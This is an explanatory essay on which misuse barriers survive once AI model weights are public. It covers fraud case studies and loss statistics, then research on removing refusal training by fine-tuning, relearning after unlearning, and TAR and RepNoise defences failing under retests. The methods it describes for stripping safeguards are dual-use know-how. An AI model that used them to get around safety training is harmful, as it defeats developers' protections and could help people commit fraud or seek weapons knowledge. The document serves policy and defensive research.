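# Technical and social barriers to AI misuse, and which of them hold once model weights are public

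## The two kinds of barrier, and what changes when weights are copied

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Typical cases are fraud, sexual images of real people produced without their consent, attacks on computer networks, and help with making biological weapons. Several obstacles usually make such harm harder to cause. AI companies build some of them into their systems. For example, a chatbot may decline a request, or a filter may block the answer. Other obstacles have little to do with AI, as when a bank holds up an odd payment, a laboratory supplier asks who is buying, or a prosecutor brings a case. How well each obstacle works depends partly on who controls the AI system, and some highly capable systems are now files that anyone can download, copy and alter.

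### Models, weights and access

A chatbot or an image generator is built around a model, a program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer trains the model on a very large body of text or images instead of programming its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the file of weights and a large enough computer can run the model and change it.

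The usual way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes. Developers also fine-tune models before release, in part to make them decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. Refusal training does not remove knowledge, so a model that declines to discuss a nerve agent may still have learned the chemistry. To keep a model from learning hazardous material in the first place, developers can try data filtering, which means leaving that material out of the training data.

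A company that runs a model as a service normally adds separate software around it. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes such filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse. It also reports that filters take extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.

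A closed model is one that users can reach only through a service its developer controls, whether a phone app or an interface that other software can call. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call open-weight models "open source", although most of their developers don't release the training data and code, and some attach licence conditions, as Meta has done with its Llama models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so the models at issue include capable ones.

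### Technical, social and mixed barriers

A technical barrier is a safeguard built into a model or into the software that runs it, such as refusal training or an output filter. A social barrier works through people or institutions. Examples include a law that lets a court punish fraud and a supplier's check on who its customers are. A well-defended target also counts as a social barrier, since its defences depend on the people who maintain them.

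Many barriers are both technical and social. Research laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies, and Bengio and colleagues list two precautions for these sales, customer checks and software that flags dangerous genetic sequences. The software is technical, but it stops nothing unless the company runs it on every order, has someone investigate the matches and is willing to lose the sale. Whether companies do this depends on law, contracts and what competing suppliers do. Such screening is a mixed barrier, meaning a technical tool that works because an institution runs or requires it.

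Specialists do not always agree on how to classify a barrier. Staged release, for example, means widening access in steps, such as from vetted users to a public service to open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a technical safeguard, while *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists it among the procedural strategies.

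Disagreement of this kind matters less because the label doesn't determine whether a barrier survives the release of the weights. That depends on whether the barrier is part of what people copy. Refusal training is technical and is in the weights. A filter on the developer's server is also technical, but it is outside the weights. So is DNA-screening software, which runs at a company that may never have dealt with the AI developer. A licence is a social barrier whose text is downloaded with the weights, but enforcing it is up to the courts.

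### Why developers publish weights

Once model weights are public, users no longer need the developer's permission or help, which makes misuse harder to prevent but is also the main argument for open weights.

The most obvious benefit of public weights is privacy. A clinic or law firm can run the model on its own machines, without an internet connection, and send no records to anyone. Public weights also help researchers, because some work on how models function internally requires the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues say the release of R1, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so most universities and many countries could not study or adapt one without public weights.

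Local control includes fine-tuning for a language that a commercial developer has little reason to serve, keeping data under local rules, and not depending on a foreign company to continue a service. Open weights also help defenders. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that security teams can inspect and adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own infrastructure to look for vulnerabilities or respond to an attack. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese developer Z.AI, has an interest in the matter because it publishes open-weight models. But the UK AI Security Institute, which is not a commercial developer, also credits open weights with greater transparency, more outside testing and a less concentrated market.

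These benefits have limits. People who have the weights still cannot repeat the training without the data and code, and having more people examine a model does not guarantee that one of them will find the flaw. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate, but more capable models are harder to judge.

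### What the developer gives up

A developer who publishes weights loses most of the controls that closed-model companies use from day to day.

Developers lose the ability to monitor use as soon as the weights are copied. On a service, the developer can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to an account, but it receives no data from a person running a downloaded copy at home. Tse and colleagues suggest some indirect signals, such as abuse of comparable closed services and modified copies posted publicly. These can reveal a type of misuse, but most individual use remains unseen.

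Filters are a less clear-cut loss, because a developer can release one with the weights, although anyone who doesn't want it can leave it out. The UK AI Security Institute still considers supplying a filter worthwhile, because it helps against accidents and unsophisticated users, and other companies can build it into their products.

A service can ask customers who they are, limit how much they use the model and ban their accounts. These controls don't apply to someone who has a copy of the weights, because they can run the model without an account.

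Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot fix a fault for every user at once, as the host of a closed model can. The developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it, and a person who was exploiting the fault has good reason to keep the old one.

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which by Casper and colleagues' count had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If a comparable fault turned up in that model, OpenAI could not withdraw it in the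 same way. A hosting site could remove the file, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but copies on private disks and other sites would remain.

This makes what a developer learns before release unusually important. Worst-case testing measures what a model can do after a capable adversary has removed its safeguards and trained it for harm. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. A closed-model developer can correct modest errors in these assessments after release.

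None of this makes closed models secure. Users find jailbreaks, which are wordings that get around refusals. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that removed safeguards through developers' own fine-tuning services. Thieves could also take a closed model's weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Unless the weights are stolen, the developer can still respond to these attacks.

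### One removal can serve many people

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal signals after release, including to remove safeguards. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes someone who has the weights to undo a safeguard. Even a safeguard that takes skill to remove may not stop people without that skill, because successful tampering produces a new file of weights that is easy to share with them.

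Tse and colleagues divide potential users into four groups: ordinary users, who do not modify weights; skilled developers with the computing power of one machine; professional teams; and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. A professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download like any other model without knowing what fine-tuning is. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

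Computing power remains a real restraint, because safeguards need to be removed only once but everyone who runs the model needs the hardware to do so. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve, and conclude that mainly well-resourced actors will be able to misuse frontier open-weight models. This conflicts somewhat with their own point about ordinary users and finished files. The difference is probably model size, since almost anyone can run a small model with its refusals removed, while a very large one still requires rented machines or a willing host. For models of any size, the skill of the ablest person willing to remove a safeguard and share the result is a better guide to how long it will last than the skill of the typical user.

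### When a barrier holds

All this suggests a simple test. A barrier holds if it still works when the person holding the copy does not cooperate.

| Barrier | Kind | Where it sits | What an uncooperative holder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Technical | In the weights | Fine-tunes it away, or downloads a copy without it |
| Data filtering | Technical | In the weights, as a gap | Has to find and supply the missing knowledge |
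| Filter on the developer's server | Technical | Outside, with the developer | Runs the copy elsewhere and never meets it |
| Filter shipped with the weights | Technical | Beside the weights | Leaves it out |
| Account ban | Mixed | Outside, with the developer | Needs no account |
| Licence terms | Social | Text in the download, force in the courts | Ignores them and risks a lawsuit |
| DNA-order screening | Mixed | Outside, at the supplier | Still has to get the order past the supplier |
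| Second identity check at login | Mixed | Outside, at the target | Still has to defeat it |

Whether a barrier survives copying depends on more than its location. A server filter sits outside the copy and fails completely, because the user's requests no longer pass through the server. Data filtering has some chance of holding, because its effect is inside the copy and there is nothing to switch off. Barriers can also hold to a degree. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make that work sufficiently onerous.

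### Defence in depth, and a nuclear precedent

No single barrier is perfect, so most proposals use defence in depth, which means combining several different barriers so that the failure of one does not let the harm through. Wellock (2016), a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the phrase to the French and German armies of the First World War, which backed up the front line with a deep system of connected trenches and strong points. The phrase entered nuclear safety through the Manhattan Project. NRC (2016) cites a 1957 government report on reactor accidents, according to which the destruction of a reactor core would endanger the public only if two further lines of defence also failed.

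According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defense in depth requires each level of protection to work independently of the others. Refusal training and a filter shipped in the same download do not meet that requirement very well, because one person with the download can remove both.

Nuclear non-proliferation, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, is a closer parallel to open weights than reactor safety is. Reactor safety is mostly about accidents, while in non-proliferation the adversary may be the government that owns the plant. Specialists in non-proliferation distinguish intrinsic barriers from extrinsic ones. *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (National Research Council, 2011) describes intrinsic barriers as technical aspects of the system, such as the type of nuclear material it uses, and extrinsic barriers as usually non-technical, such as treaties and international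 safeguards.

Specialists have argued for decades over how much each kind of barrier contributes. A US review in the late 1970s found that some fuel cycles resist proliferation better than others, notably those that avoid highly enriched uranium and pure plutonium. Soon afterwards, an international evaluation involving more than 60 nations and organisations did not name a best design and concluded that institutional factors were likely to matter more than technological ones. NERAC's *Technological Opportunities to Increase the Proliferation Resistance of Global Civilian Nuclear Power* (2001), a report by advisers to the US Department of Energy, describes both studies and adds that no reactor or fuel cycle is foolproof. It also describes how an intrinsic barrier can weaken over time. Spent fuel is so radioactive that few people could steal it, but the radiation fades over decades, and guarding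 the fuel then matters more. The IAEA's *Proliferation Resistance and Safeguardability Assessment Tools (PROSA)* repeats the agency's settled position that both kinds of barrier are essential and neither is sufficient by itself.

The parallel with nuclear inspection is limited. Nuclear inspectors work in known facilities, under agreements the owner has signed, and they count scarce material whose diversion leaves a gap in the accounts. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, and the person who copies it has usually not agreed to any inspection. Institutional barriers can therefore do less to control an open-weight model itself, and they have to work mainly at points the holder of the copy does not control, such as a DNA supplier's order desk, a bank's payment system or the network under attack. Such work is called societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an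 AI capability while taking its existence and spread as given.

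## Tracing a misuse step by step and sorting the barriers: the example of fraud

A barrier to one misuse may do nothing against another. A DNA supplier's customer checks, for example, don't stop a forged payment request. To find out which barriers remain after a model's weights are released, we therefore need to follow a particular misuse from the intention to the harm. Fraud is a good first example because it is common, people already use AI to commit it, and there is unusually good British evidence on how losses changed after new rules made banks pay for them.

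### The procedure

The analysis starts with a list of the steps an attacker must complete, in order, for the harm to happen. Someone who wants to defraud a company by impersonating its director must get hold of a model, produce a convincing message or voice, reach an employee, persuade that employee to pay, and move the money where the bank can't recover it. Another analyst might divide the same fraud into four steps or nine, which is fine as long as the list includes everything the attacker depends on.

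Then list the barriers at each link and ask three questions about each one:

- Who runs it?
- Can the attacker switch it off or go round it?
- Can anyone improve it after the weights are public?

The last question matters because released weights stay available while attackers gain experience, so a barrier that nobody can improve will probably get weaker.

The answers roughly sort each barrier as lost, weakened or intact. A barrier is lost if a person with a copy of the weights can easily ignore it. It is weakened if it still stops some attempts, but fewer than before. It is intact if public weights make little difference to how it works. An intact barrier may still be ineffective. If a bank never checked unusual payments, the release of a model's weights takes no protection away from its customers, who were already poorly protected.

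### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give a framework for finding the barriers outside the model. Societal adaptation takes a capability's existence and spread as given, so it excludes refusal training and decisions about release, which they call capability-modifying interventions. They compare this division to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and adjusting to the warming that happens anyway.

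Their causal chain has five stages: development of a capability, its diffusion to users, a harmful use, an initial harm, and the wider impact. Adaptation works on the last three. Avoidance makes the harmful use more difficult or costly. Defence reduces the chance that a harmful use succeeds when it does occur. Remedy limits what follows once the initial harm has occurred.

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with spear phishing, which means sending messages tailored to trick a particular person into giving up passwords, money or access. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write such messages and steal secrets from an arms manufacturer. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files (defence), and keep some misleading documents on its servers (remedy). A companion essay,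 *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, applies the same scheme to financial scams, with law enforcement as avoidance, spam filters and public awareness as defence, and insurance or compensation as remedy.

The scheme sorts each barrier by the stage at which it has its effect, which may come before the barrier operates. Courts punish fraud after it happens, but Bernardi and colleagues put punishment under avoidance because the threat of it deters people beforehand. Similarly, requiring a bank to repay a victim compensates the victim and can also give the bank a reason to stop the next scam.

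The framework helps people think of barriers but does not rank them, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about the merits of the measures they list.

### Which attackers to plan for

A barrier may stop one type of attacker and not another, so the second question must be answered for each type. The four types of user that Tse and colleagues distinguish fit fraud fairly well. Ordinary users can write a false invoice in good English with an unmodified model. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model to imitate a company's style. Professional teams can build a system that researches targets, sends messages and answers replies. Well-resourced actors could do all this at a much larger scale, though most fraud does not require them.

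The four types interact, so looking at each one separately gives the wrong answer. A release reaches all of them at once, the developer cannot choose which ones get access, and ordinary users can download models that a professional team has modified. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers may need to treat a capability as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

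This kind of sharing works much less well against barriers outside the model. Once a team publishes a model without refusals, anyone can download it, but each fraudster still has to get past the payment checks at every company they target. Criminals share scripts and advice, which makes this somewhat easier over time but doesn't eliminate the work.

### Working through a fraud

Suppose a fraudster downloads a text model and a voice-cloning model and wants an accounts clerk to pay a false invoice.

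The developer's monitoring and account bans fail at the first step, because the fraudster runs both models at home. Refusal training does little at the second step. Copies without refusals are easy to share, and even a model that still refuses harmful requests has little evidence of fraud, since a forged payment reminder reads much like a real one.

Developers also try to mark what their models produce. A watermark is a hidden pattern in text, sound or images that software can detect, and a label is a record of origin attached to the file. Services usually add these marks before sending the output to the user. Tse and colleagues point out that a person running an open-weight model locally can avoid these marks, and can remove marking built into the weights by fine-tuning or editing the model. A built-in watermark may still catch some careless fraudsters, who may not bother to remove it because,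 unlike a refusal, it doesn't get in their way. But it helps only if someone checks for it, and a missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the message. Marking genuine material is more promising, since a company can sign its own messages without the fraudster's cooperation.

The message then has to reach the clerk. Email filters rely partly on wording, and AI can help the fraudster get past that check. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes investment scammers using AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. Filters can also check the sender's address, the links and the pattern of sending, which better wording doesn't change. Telephone filters rely mostly on the calling number and the pattern of calls, so a cloned voice makes little difference. A fraudster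 can avoid both kinds of filter by using a messaging app.

AI has probably made the most difference at the link where the clerk has to believe the message. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written phishing emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as emails by communications professionals. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants with a moderate knowledge of phishing rated AI-written emails as realistic and not very suspicious. Across 35 such emails, the more personalised ones tended to arouse less suspicion (rank correlation −0.49). These ratings are weaker evidence than people's behaviour when they receive such emails unannounced, because people who are rating emails are not busy with something else.

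AI changes fraud mainly by reducing the time a person spends tailoring each message. This doesn't make it better than a skilled human fraudster, but that time used to limit how many people a fraudster could approach with tailored messages. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested a tool that searched for public information about each target, wrote a personal email and sent it, with 101 recruited participants.

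Companies can rely less on the employee's judgement if they adopt a call-back rule. Before paying, someone rings the supposed sender on a number the company already has. A case at Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, shows why the number matters. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message in February that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. The fraudsters then called him in the cloned voice of a partner at a prominent law firm to confirm the instruction. The chairman had his finance department arrange the transfers, and €95 million left the bank. A call from Fideuram to the real lawyer would very likely have exposed the fraud. One case doesn't show how much call-backs save in general.

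The bank can still delay the payment after the clerk approves it, and once the money has left, banks and police can try to freeze it. The FBI describes a case from 2025 in which a victim in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account in March while buying a property, and the FBI asked the receiving bank to freeze it. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier warning, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They were false, and the sending bank recalled the money. The FBI does not say that AI was involved, but these checks would have worked the same way if a model had written the emails.

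Reimbursement and prosecution come last. Open weights make prosecution somewhat harder, because investigators cannot ask an AI company for the records of a model running on a private computer. Tse and colleagues also note that unmarked content makes it harder to trace who is responsible. Investigators can still use bank and telephone records.

| Barrier | Who runs it | Can the attacker switch it off or avoid it? | Can it improve after release? | Mark |
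|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | Developer | Yes, by running a copy at home | Not for downloaded copies | Lost |
| Refusal training | Developer, before release | Yes, or can download a copy without it | Only in new models | Lost |
| Watermark or label added by a service | Developer or host | Yes, by running a copy at home | Not for downloaded copies | Lost |
| Watermark built into the weights | Developer, before release | Yes, but may not bother | Only in new models | Weakened |
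| Email filtering | Email provider or employer | Can vary the wording or change channel | Yes | Weakened |
| Telephone filtering | Telephone company | Can use a messaging app | Yes | Intact |
| Employee's judgement | Employee | Can deceive it more cheaply than before | Somewhat, with training | Weakened |
| Call-back to a known number | Employer | Only by controlling that number or talking the employee out of the call | Yes | Intact |
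| Payment delay | Bank | Can coach the customer or choose another payment route | Yes | Intact |
| Freezing and recall | Banks and police | Can try to move the money first | Yes | Intact |
| Reimbursement | Banks, under regulation | Can steer victims to payments it does not cover | Yes | Intact |
| Prosecution | Police and courts | Can work from abroad | Yes | Weakened |

### How much fraud involves AI

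The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, reporting losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related total. In business email compromise, the type of fraud closest to the false-invoice example, victims attributed only $30 million of the $3.05 billion in losses to scams involving AI.

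These figures almost certainly understate AI use, because they depend on victims noticing it and victims don't notice a well-made fake. The FBI draws the same inference from the gap between AI-related investment losses and the $8.6 billion total. Some victims may also wrongly blame AI, but this error is probably smaller.

The figures also don't measure how much fraud AI has added. If a scammer who used to write emails by hand now uses a model, the complaint counts as AI-related even if the victim would have lost the same amount anyway. AI-related complaints involve about $40,000 on average, roughly twice the figure for all complaints, but much of that difference probably reflects the large share of investment scams, which are costly with or without AI. The FBI's categories don't separate downloaded models from hosted ones, so they can't be used to determine the marginal risk of open weights.

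### Whether the surviving checks reduce losses

The best evidence concerns reimbursement in the United Kingdom. In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) began requiring banks and other payment firms to repay most victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal tricks a customer into sending money. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Before the rule, many large banks already repaid victims under a voluntary code, but receiving firms generally paid nothing.

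Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the new rule. It used data from 23 firms that handle 95% of payments on Faster Payments, the country's near-instant transfer system. After the rule took effect, the monthly value of scams was about 21% lower, equivalent to £73 million a year, and scam payments fell from around 40,000 a month to 35,000.

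The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. Frontier Economics attributes at least part of the fall to the rule, because firms said it was a reason they invested in fraud controls and because losses fell most at firms with the highest earlier fraud rates. The second point is only suggestive, since firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway. Fraud might well have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, in which case the 21% fall understates the rule's effect.

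UK Finance, the banking trade body, reported a rise in scam claims in 2025, but it counts claims when firms close them, while Frontier Economics counts scams when they happen. Investment scams can take more than a year to come to light, so many of the 2025 claims probably concern older scams. For the same reason, the 21% figure provides little information about the scams that take longest to come to light.

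Firms responded to the rule by monitoring accounts more closely, making warnings more specific, having specialist staff talk to customers in the middle of a scam, and delaying payments. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code introduced a system for holding risky payments, along with several other measures, and reported losses about 50% below its forecast. Frontier Economics did not measure the effect of delays separately, so the evidence is stronger for the combined measures than for any one of them.

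Repayment doesn't seem to have made customers careless. Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in customer behaviour affected fraud levels, and only 24% of consumers knew about the policy. The PSR (2026) reports that firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care.

The more serious doubt is whether the rule has shifted scams to payments it does not cover. It excludes international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and international scams have increased. Frontier Economics estimates the yearly benefit at £17 million to £29 million after firms' costs. If the rule caused the whole increase in international scams, and if slow scams fell as much as the others, the estimate becomes a range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks a net benefit is likely. But the gap in coverage could matter a great deal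 for AI-assisted fraud, because nearly three-quarters of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency.

Recovery after payment is less dependable. The FBI tried to freeze transfers in 3,900 cases in 2025 and stopped $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58%. It tried only when it thought a freeze was worth attempting, often because the victim had reported quickly. In the UK, sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of all reimbursable claims.

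Police work helps some victims, but it is small compared with the amount of fraud. Joint operations by the FBI and Indian police led to about 175 arrests in 2025, while US victims of call-centre fraud filed more than 80,000 complaints and lost over $2.9 billion. Arrest counts are also weak evidence of how many people the threat of prosecution deters.

### Common errors in sorting

The most common mistake is to count a provider's monitoring as a barrier against someone who runs the model at home. Leaving monitoring out of the analysis is also a mistake, because many people lack the hardware to run open-weight models and use them through a hosting company, which can watch for abuse. The mark for monitoring should therefore include which attacker it applies to.

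It is also easy to count one barrier twice, because a second check adds much only if the attacker has to defeat it separately. Refusal training and a built-in watermark are not separate in this sense, since the same person can remove both from the same file. At Fideuram, the message and the telephone call came from the same fraudsters, so they were not two independent pieces of evidence.

Another error is to judge every barrier by the same attacker's skill. The best attacker's skill matters most for a safeguard in the weights, but the typical fraudster's skill is a much better guide for a call-back rule or a payment delay, because each fraudster has to get past those checks individually.

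A barrier's mark applies only to the chain being traced. Payment delays are intact against invoice fraud, but they do nothing to stop someone who makes sexual images at home and asks nobody for money. Network intrusion and biological weapons need their own chains, with different people running the barriers.

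## Testing whether safeguards trained into the model survive

Refusal training counted as lost in the fraud example. Since 2023, researchers have measured how little effort it takes to remove, and several groups have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove. These groups have often reported large gains, but most of the gains shrank or disappeared when other people repeated the tests.

### Why refusal training is shallow

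A language model gains most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Refusal training comes afterwards and is much smaller. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or score its replies to such requests and reward refusals. This makes a refusal the most likely reply to a harmful request but leaves the earlier knowledge in place.

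*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that people who fine-tune a model for misuse are often just removing its refusals. It also cites earlier work that traced refusal to a single pattern in a model's internal signals, which may be why small changes can undo it.

In the best-known demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on between 10 and 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. One was Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, and the other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through a paid service. The team then tested both models on 330 other harmful instructions from 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibited. The fine-tuning had removed most of the effect of safety training in both models,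 even though developers use thousands or even millions of examples for that training. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, and the fine-tuning cost less than $0.20.

Ten examples with no openly harmful content also worked, so a company that screens its customers' training data can still miss an attack. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sets weakened refusals too, though less. Qi and colleagues imagine a firm that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students and removes some of its safeguards without noticing. A more durable safeguard could be useful even if it only prevented such accidents. Most of the research described below is about the much harder problem of stopping someone who wants to remove the safeguard.

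### Unlearning, and why the knowledge comes back

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. Unlike with data filtering, the model has already learned the material. Some unlearning methods train the model to predict hazardous text badly. Others, including the widely used RMU, scramble the internal signals that such text produces.

To test whether safeguards survive, researchers often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but don't ask about weapons directly. A model that guesses gets about 25% right.

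A score near 25% could mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model no longer shows it on this test. One way to find out is to train the model a little more and see how fast the score rises. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain why it often rises quickly. Training changes a model by following gradients, which give the direction and size of each adjustment to the weights. In one small training step, a forbidden ability can improve by at most roughly the step size, times a constant, times the strength of the gradient in the directions that affect that ability. Ordinary unlearning lowers the ability at release but doesn't limit that gradient, so two models that give identical answers at release can relearn at very different speeds.

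Li and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, that had never seen certain facts about 20 invented authors. They applied four unlearning methods to suppress the subject in advance, then trained the model on other facts about the same authors. The score for how much of the text the model could reproduce rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU and from 0.112 to 0.326 with NPO. The methods had some effect, since they ended with lower scores than the rest, but a very low score at release was a poor predictor of the score after further training.

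### Training against a simulated attacker

If further training brings the ability back, a developer can try to include that further training in the development process. This is the idea behind Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, to the model.
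2. Play the attacker. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous material for 64 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Vary the training data between rounds.
3. Measure how much of the harmful ability the attacked copy has regained.
4. Measure how well the original model, which nobody has attacked, still handles harmless text.
5. Adjust the original's weights to improve both measurements, discard the copy and repeat.

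In the experiments on weapons-related knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds. The whole procedure searches for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}\sim A_{\mathrm{train}}}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta);\,D_{\mathrm{TR}})\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;\,D_{\mathrm{retain}})$$

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and 𝔼 is the average over the attacks in the training set. The first penalty, L_TR, is large when the attacked model does well on the hazardous material D_TR. The second, L_retain, is large when the unattacked model gets worse at predicting harmless text, or when its internal signals on that text move further from those of the starting model. The two λs set how much each penalty counts, and were 4 and 1 in these experiments.

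It would take a great deal of computation to calculate exactly how a change in the original weights would carry through 64 steps of an attacker's training. TAR approximates this by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, so it can apply the correction calculated for the attacked copy directly to the original.

The safeguard's strength also depends heavily on the choice of L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. The error was huge for the attacker's first few training steps but almost zero afterward, so an attacker could overcome the safeguard by continuing to train. They got better results by making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next word, and this effect lasted for all 64 steps.

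They then attacked the finished model in 28 ways, mostly with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and sometimes with 5,000. They assumed an attacker would not use a large fraction of the computing power that went into the original training, since anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards. The percentages below are the share of questions answered correctly, and a good safeguard keeps the WMDP scores near 25%.

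| Subject | WMDP, no safeguard | WMDP with RMU, before → after attacks | WMDP with TAR, before → after attacks | Other knowledge, no safeguard → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 57.7 | 24.0 → 31.3 | 67.3 → 54.9 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 → 44.6 | 29.2 → 27.6 | 68.2 → 57.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 39.9 | 26.3 → 29.5 | 68.2 → 55.8 |

These results would be impressive if they held up. TAR did much less for refusals. After tampering, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that two of the 28 attacks, which used a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, got through the weapons-knowledge safeguard. The researchers expected later work to fix this easily. An attacker who can pick the method would choose one of those two, so the averages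 in the table are a poor measure of protection against such an attacker.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise, using the models their developers had published. RepNoise pushes a model's internal signals for harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers had reported that a model trained with it still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

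The original RepNoise test used the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them, kept everything else the same and ran the attack five times. At two of the training settings, the most harmful of the five resulting models was about as harmful as an unprotected model. The published result was within the range they found, so it was genuine, but the order of the examples happened to favor RepNoise.

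The same thing happened with TAR. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely on biosecurity questions and that the other raised accuracy to about 45%. Over five runs, each of the three attacks reached more than 60% in its best run, close to the unprotected model's accuracy. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so the best run matters more than the average when judging the safeguard. Switching to a more widely used training program or slightly changing the training settings made the attacks even more reliable.

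One version of TAR failed without any fine-tuning. It scored at chance on the biosecurity questions in the official format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. TAR's developers had meanwhile found that biology material had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and they released a corrected version without this weakness.

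The corrected version, however, often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also complied with more harmful requests outside biology than the original model did, perhaps because the new training had overwritten some of the refusal training. The original evaluation had measured the loss of ability with a single multiple-choice test, which showed a drop of about 12 points and missed most of these problems.

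Qi and colleagues said that these defences might still make attacks harder in some cases, and that future versions might be better. Their main criticism was that developers made claims much broader than their tests supported.

### Larger tests in 2026

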